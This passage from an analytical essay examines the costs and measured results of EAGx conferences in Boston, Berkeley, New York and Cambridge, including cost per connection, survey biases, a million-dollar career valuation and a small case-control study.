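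The Harvard and MIT groups have since built up regular events. In October 2024, Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* recorded a grant of $1.17 million towards their operating costs, through a local nonprofit that supports both groups. *Workshops and Events Lead*, a job advertisement on the listings site Teal, describes five workshops each academic year in Essex, Massachusetts, with plans for eight a year. Each has about 40 participants and ten guests, and the organisers look for guests at leading AI safety research organisations. At an EAGx, by contrast, the experienced attendees are spread across all the causes.

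These workshops also attract students from other cities. The Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC) finished an eight-week course with ten of its own facilitators in spring 2025. That April, its members travelled to Essex, where they heard speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Redwood Research, and met AI safety groups from Harvard, MIT, Boston University and Georgia Tech.

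## Judging the cost and the results

The organisers of EAGxBoston spent $484,881.86 on their 2022 conference, or $535.78 for each of about 905 attendees. But 935 people answered the first question on the feedback survey, so at least one of these numbers is not an accurate count of attendees. Dividing the total by 935 would give about $519 each.

The total was more than CEA or the organisers had first budgeted, though that budget did not allow for about 1,000 people. Venue and catering cost much more than at recent EA Global conferences in London, but about the same as the other quotes the team received in Boston. The venue professionals who worked with the team guessed that a ticket to a similar event would cost $400–800.

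### Why these cities are expensive

New York's organisers spent two and a half months looking for a venue. They found over 150 candidates, contacted more than 40, visited at least 12 and negotiated with four. Some attendees were uneasy about how luxurious the chosen venue looked, but it was the cheapest that fitted the available dates. It charged per expected attendee for both rooms and food. Since the venue could not guarantee enough food for unexpected guests, the team guessed high and paid for people who never came.

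In Berkeley, the venue's price depended on a minimum spend on food and drink from the hotel's own caterers, and the organisers also had to fill 75 hotel rooms. CEA's *How much do EAGs cost and why* (2023) explains that large venues often stand empty, so they have to earn their money on the days they are full. They also tend to quote a low price for the space and make up for it on the catering, which customers may not price until it feels too late to switch. Dinner at the Oakland Marriott, whose caterers served the Berkeley conference, averaged about $80 a head.

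CEA wrote in December 2024 that venues for 200–600 people are easier to find than larger ones, and that EAGx teams often get cheap university buildings, though these can be harder to work with. The Berkeley retrospective raises the possibility of a smaller EAGx in a University of California building, but notes that it would be a very different conference.

### What organisers cut after FTX collapsed

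After FTX collapsed in November 2022 and EA lost one of its largest donors, CEA planned to cut some meals and most travel grants for 2023, according to *EA Global in 2022 and plans for 2023*. Berkeley's organisers had already booked their venue. Their conference drew unwanted attention from journalists, and CEA's community health staff advised the organisers to consider setting aside places to talk about FTX.

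Berkeley served five meals and no snacks, and most complaints were about food. One respondent would have accepted much worse food in return for more meals, because meals were a good time to talk. Having fewer meals may matter less than this suggests. When CEA dropped dinner from its Bay Area EA Global in 2023, attendees booked about as many meetings and reported about as many connections as at conferences with dinner.

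The New York conference was one of the first that CEA approved after the collapse, and its organisers often thought it would not happen. They got a definite budget less than four months beforehand, and once they had signed for the venue they had to economise on everything else. Arthur Malone, the lead organiser, spent about 50 hours looking for savings and found at least $5,000. His time cost $1,900 at $38 an hour, so the return was decent, but the search took him away from other work at a busy time.

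The New York team saved over $5,000 more by not hiring a video crew, after noticing that most talks from earlier EAGx events had fewer than 100 views online. (Berkeley's organizers had turned down a $20,000 quote to record in a single room and found their own way of recording for under $650.) The New York team also served no dinner on Saturday or Sunday. Attendees left to eat and most did not return, so the venue was almost empty after 8 pm, with as many staff as attendees in the last hour. *EAGxNYC Retrospective* concludes that the overtime fees alone would have justified closing early.

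Costs have since fallen. Net of revenue, the average in-person EAGx cost the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) about $845 per attendee in 2023 and $580 in 2024, while attendees rated the conferences about as highly as before. Herbert reports an even lower cost of €387 per attendee in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025*. For 2026, CEA gives a range of $500–2,000 per person across its events, with EAGx on the lower side.

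### Counting connections

CEA judges its conferences mainly by the number of new connections. A connection is a person whom an attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour, such as commenting on a draft blog post. This can be someone they first met at the conference or an acquaintance they would not have asked before. To estimate the total, CEA multiplies the average number survey respondents report by the number of attendees.

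| Edition | Connections per person | Estimated total | Cost per connection | Recommendation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston 2022 | 9.61 | about 8,700 | about $56 | 8.99 |
| Berkeley 2022 | 8.1 | about 4,500–4,900 | – | 8.5 |
| Cambridge 2023 | about 8.4 | about 4,200 | £53 ($67) | 8.7 |
| New York 2023 | about 10.9 | about 5,400 | about $85–93 | 8.94 |

Boston's cost per connection is its cost per attendee, $535.78, divided by the average of 9.61 connections per attendee. Cambridge's average assumes that the planned 500 people came. New York's organisers said only that their cost per connection was high, so the range in the table is an estimate. It is based on CEA's statement that EAGx events cost up to $900 per person and $500,000 per event, with New York as an example of the higher end. Those two limits give $85 and $93 per connection.

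These costs do not all cover the same things. The EAGxCambridge team included its core organisers' pay, which most teams leave out. Without it, Cambridge cost £43.46 ($55) per connection. Boston's organisers did not say whether they had included their own pay. If they hadn't, the two conferences cost almost the same per connection, although Boston was nearly twice the size. Cambridge also kept its costs down by limiting travel grants, which moved some of the expense to attendees.

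The averages are also hard to interpret. Boston's organisers thought theirs was high because many attendees had discovered EA during the pandemic and had never been to an event. New York's average was the highest of any EAGx in the United States, according to *EAGxNYC 2023*, and the conference app recorded a higher figure still, about 13.4 per person. But the app's count may include contacts an attendee couldn't ask for a favour, and may leave out people who exchanged details in person at meetups.

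The cost per connection varies much more outside these cities. EAGxLatAm 2023 produced just over 1,000 connections at $225 each, whereas attendees at the 2025 Amsterdam conference made an average of ten connections each, at about €39 per connection.

### What a connection is worth

If the 66% of Berkeley attendees who did not answer the survey made half as many connections as those who did, the average would fall from 8.1 to about 5.4, and the total to roughly 3,000–3,300. In CEA's *The best EA Global yet?*, the events team acknowledged that the method probably overestimates connections, since the keenest attendees are likely both to make more of them and to fill in the form. The team also had some evidence that the bias was small. At EA Global in London in 2021, 74% of in-person attendees responded, and people who answered early reported no more connections than people who needed prompting.

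The Boston organisers got many responses by asking everyone to sit in silence at the end and fill in the form. But many people stopped partway through, and the organisers did not say how many answered the question about connections.

Even an accurate count of connections would give each one the same weight. Boston's organisers called the measure "slightly dubious" and illustrated the problem with two hypothetical attendees. One makes two connections and plans to found an organisation with both of them. The other swaps numbers with ten people after two hours of singing Queen at the afterparty, and so counts for five times as much.

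A critic of CEA's London figures argued that a conference can raise its number of connections by admitting more juniors, who will mostly connect with one another. The number of useful meetings between juniors and seniors may not rise, and could even fall if seniors have to talk to more people before finding a good match. Ollie Base of CEA largely agreed, calling the number of connections one of several decent proxies and promising to look for something better. The criticism applies directly to a conference like Boston's, where the organisers wanted most attendees to be newcomers.

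The Cambridge organisers tried to improve on a simple count of connections by asking attendees how many were "impactful", meaning that they might speed up the attendee's path to doing good, for instance by leading to a job or a collaboration. Attendees called about 1,700 of the 4,200 connections impactful, which put the cost at about £131 per impactful connection. The organisers warned that people don't usually know how impactful a connection is.

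### Recommendation scores and planned actions

Attendees also rate how likely they are to recommend an EAGx to a friend with similar interests. The four conferences scored between 8.5 and 8.99 out of 10, too close together to help much in judging which did more good. Boston's organisers quoted an events industry rule of thumb that your best friend's wedding would score 8.0. A high score shows that people enjoyed the weekend and thought it worthwhile, which matters if the organisers want them to come back, but it doesn't show that they did anything differently afterwards.

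At the Cambridge conference, 82% of survey respondents said they planned to take at least one action from a list because of the event. According to the organisers' summary, 14.5% resolved to found an EA organisation and 30% to work full-time for one or in a main cause area. If respondents were typical of the 500 attendees, more than 70 people would have resolved over one weekend to found an organisation.

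The summary presents these as percentages of people, but a note under the chart says that its percentages are of all the actions reported. If the 14.5% comes from the chart, the true proportion of people depends on how many actions each respondent chose. If they chose two on average, it would be 29%, which is even harder to believe. Either way, many respondents must have been reporting something they hoped to do. The organisers advised readers to treat the figures with caution. They also gave some firmer examples of the conference leading to job applications, internships and research collaborations, but did not count them.

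### Boston's million-dollar career

Boston's organisers made the boldest attempt to show that a conference is worth its cost. They assumed that persuading a young person to commit fully to a high-impact career is worth about $1 million. The conference would then pay for itself if it moved each attendee about 0.1% of the way towards such a career. Based on what attendees had reported, the organisers thought this was likely.

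The organisers' figure of 0.1% per person is too high, which makes the conference look worse than it should. At $1 million per career, $484,882 is equivalent to 0.485 of a career, or about 0.05% for each of the 905 people. The organisers may have divided one whole career among roughly 1,000 attendees, which gives 0.1%.

The valuation is much shakier. They took $1 million as roughly what a median graduate earns in a lifetime, and called this conservative because a high-impact career might be worth far more. But the graduate would have had some career anyway, so only the difference in value between the two careers can be credited to the conference. Suppose the new career is worth $200,000 more to the world than the old one, and one in ten of those who commit follow through. Each commitment is then worth $20,000, and the conference needs about 24 of them to break even, or one for every 37 attendees.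 Those numbers are invented, and the answer depends almost entirely on such guesses. Someone who thinks a good AI safety researcher is worth many millions could choose others that make the conference look well worth its cost.

The organisers noted that a commitment can turn out to be worth nothing, and that a conference can do good in other ways, such as by inspiring pledges or new local groups. But breaking even is a low standard for a funder who could spend the money elsewhere. Boston's conference cost more than twice the £164,884 that Open Philanthropy granted to run Cambridge's AI safety hub. The calculation also leaves out the attendees' time, which some of them could have spent on other valuable work.

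The argument also depends on knowing what attendees would have done if they had stayed at home. A student who travels to Boston to ask about AI safety careers might well have entered the field anyway.

### Did attendees change careers?

Base tried to answer this for CEA in February and March 2023, with a survey about events in the second half of 2022, including Berkeley's. About 500 people responded, some 90% of them from EAGx events and the rest from smaller retreats. Counting staff and organiser time, the EAGx events had cost about $880 per person. (This may be too low for the in-person ones. Base's averages appear to include a virtual conference that cost only $50–80 a head.)

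Base estimated that 16% of the value would have arisen without CEA's support and subtracted it. After this adjustment, each connection cost about $152 and each impactful connection about $378. Boston's and Cambridge's own figures imply far lower costs, but they leave out some expenses and don't make this adjustment. Attendees later reported about as many connections as they had at the time, which is mildly reassuring.

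Base then read the respondents' accounts of what resulted from the events and gave them points. Starting a project in an EA cause area scored 50, a job, internship or full-time grant 20, a change of cause area 10, a future collaborator 5, and being inspired to take an opportunity more seriously 1. Base adjusted each score for how likely the respondent thought the outcome would have been without the event. The three highest-scoring accounts from each event made up 20–55% of its points. Base admitted that the scale exaggerates this pattern, but a new job matters more than a pleasant conversation with or without the scale.

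Some of the stories were about AI safety. One respondent, who was accepted by SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, said that without the Singapore conference they would never have had the courage to apply, or received funding for independent alignment research. Another met AI safety researchers who helped them enter the field. Base did not publish separate results for Berkeley or count how many people had moved into AI safety.

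CEA now sends a follow-up survey three to four months after every EAGx, but only about 5–10% of attendees respond. CEA's December 2024 update describes an attendee at EAGxAustin who heard about a chance to co-found an AI governance project and applied. After that year's Bay Area EA Global, one attendee became a research fellow at an AI safety organisation, and another received an offer to be chief operating officer of a small one. CEA chose these examples as illustrations, and none comes from an EAGx in the five cities. The update appeared barely three months after Berkeley's 2024 conference.

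A comparison group would help, and Australia's organisers recruited one. In *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees before EAGxAustralia 2023 and again six months later, along with people from EA mailing lists and groups who did not attend. They asked about donations, events, views on causes, and applications for EA jobs and grants. Of 20 numerical measures, only the change in donations differed significantly between the groups. Fodor and Tidmarsh attributed this to asking about donations over the previous six months, which made people who give once a year, at the end of Australia's tax year in June, seem to have stopped giving.

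The study included only 78 people, 38 of whom had attended a conference. A commenter calculated that it had a 23% chance of detecting a difference of the size the authors seemed to find on many questions, and would have needed about 200 people in each group to reach 80%. CEA's events team replied that the value of a conference often comes from just a few people, which this kind of study would probably miss. If a conference transforms the careers of one attendee in ten, a group of 38 attendees would include about four such people.

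The result on connections is harder to explain away. Respondents reported how many people in EA they knew well enough to ask for a favour, which is nearly CEA's definition of a connection. Attendees started with an average of 12.9, and the number did not change significantly relative to those who stayed away. If they had kept the eight or nine new connections that attendees of in-person EAGx events typically report, the number would have risen by more than half, and even a small study would have had a good chance of detecting that. Perhaps many of the connections fade. A commenter on Base's analysis, who had been to about five EA Global or EAGx conferences, said that six months on there was basically nobody left they would ask for a favour.

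CEA may yet produce better evidence. It says it tracks how many of the people its programmes have reached go on to take significant action. In early 2026, a new staff member hired to build up its evaluation work called measuring CEA's effect on careers and donations a top priority, but was "still in learning mode".

Fodor and Tidmarsh also suggested taking about sixty applicants on the borderline of acceptance, admitting half of them at random and surveying everyone six months later. Another attendee objected that borderline applicants may not be the ones who benefit most, and that rejection hurts. But organisers already reject people when places run out, as Berkeley's did on the last day of admissions in 2022. Choosing among qualified applicants by lottery would have disappointed no more people, and a few such lotteries in different cities could have provided the 200 people needed in each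 group.
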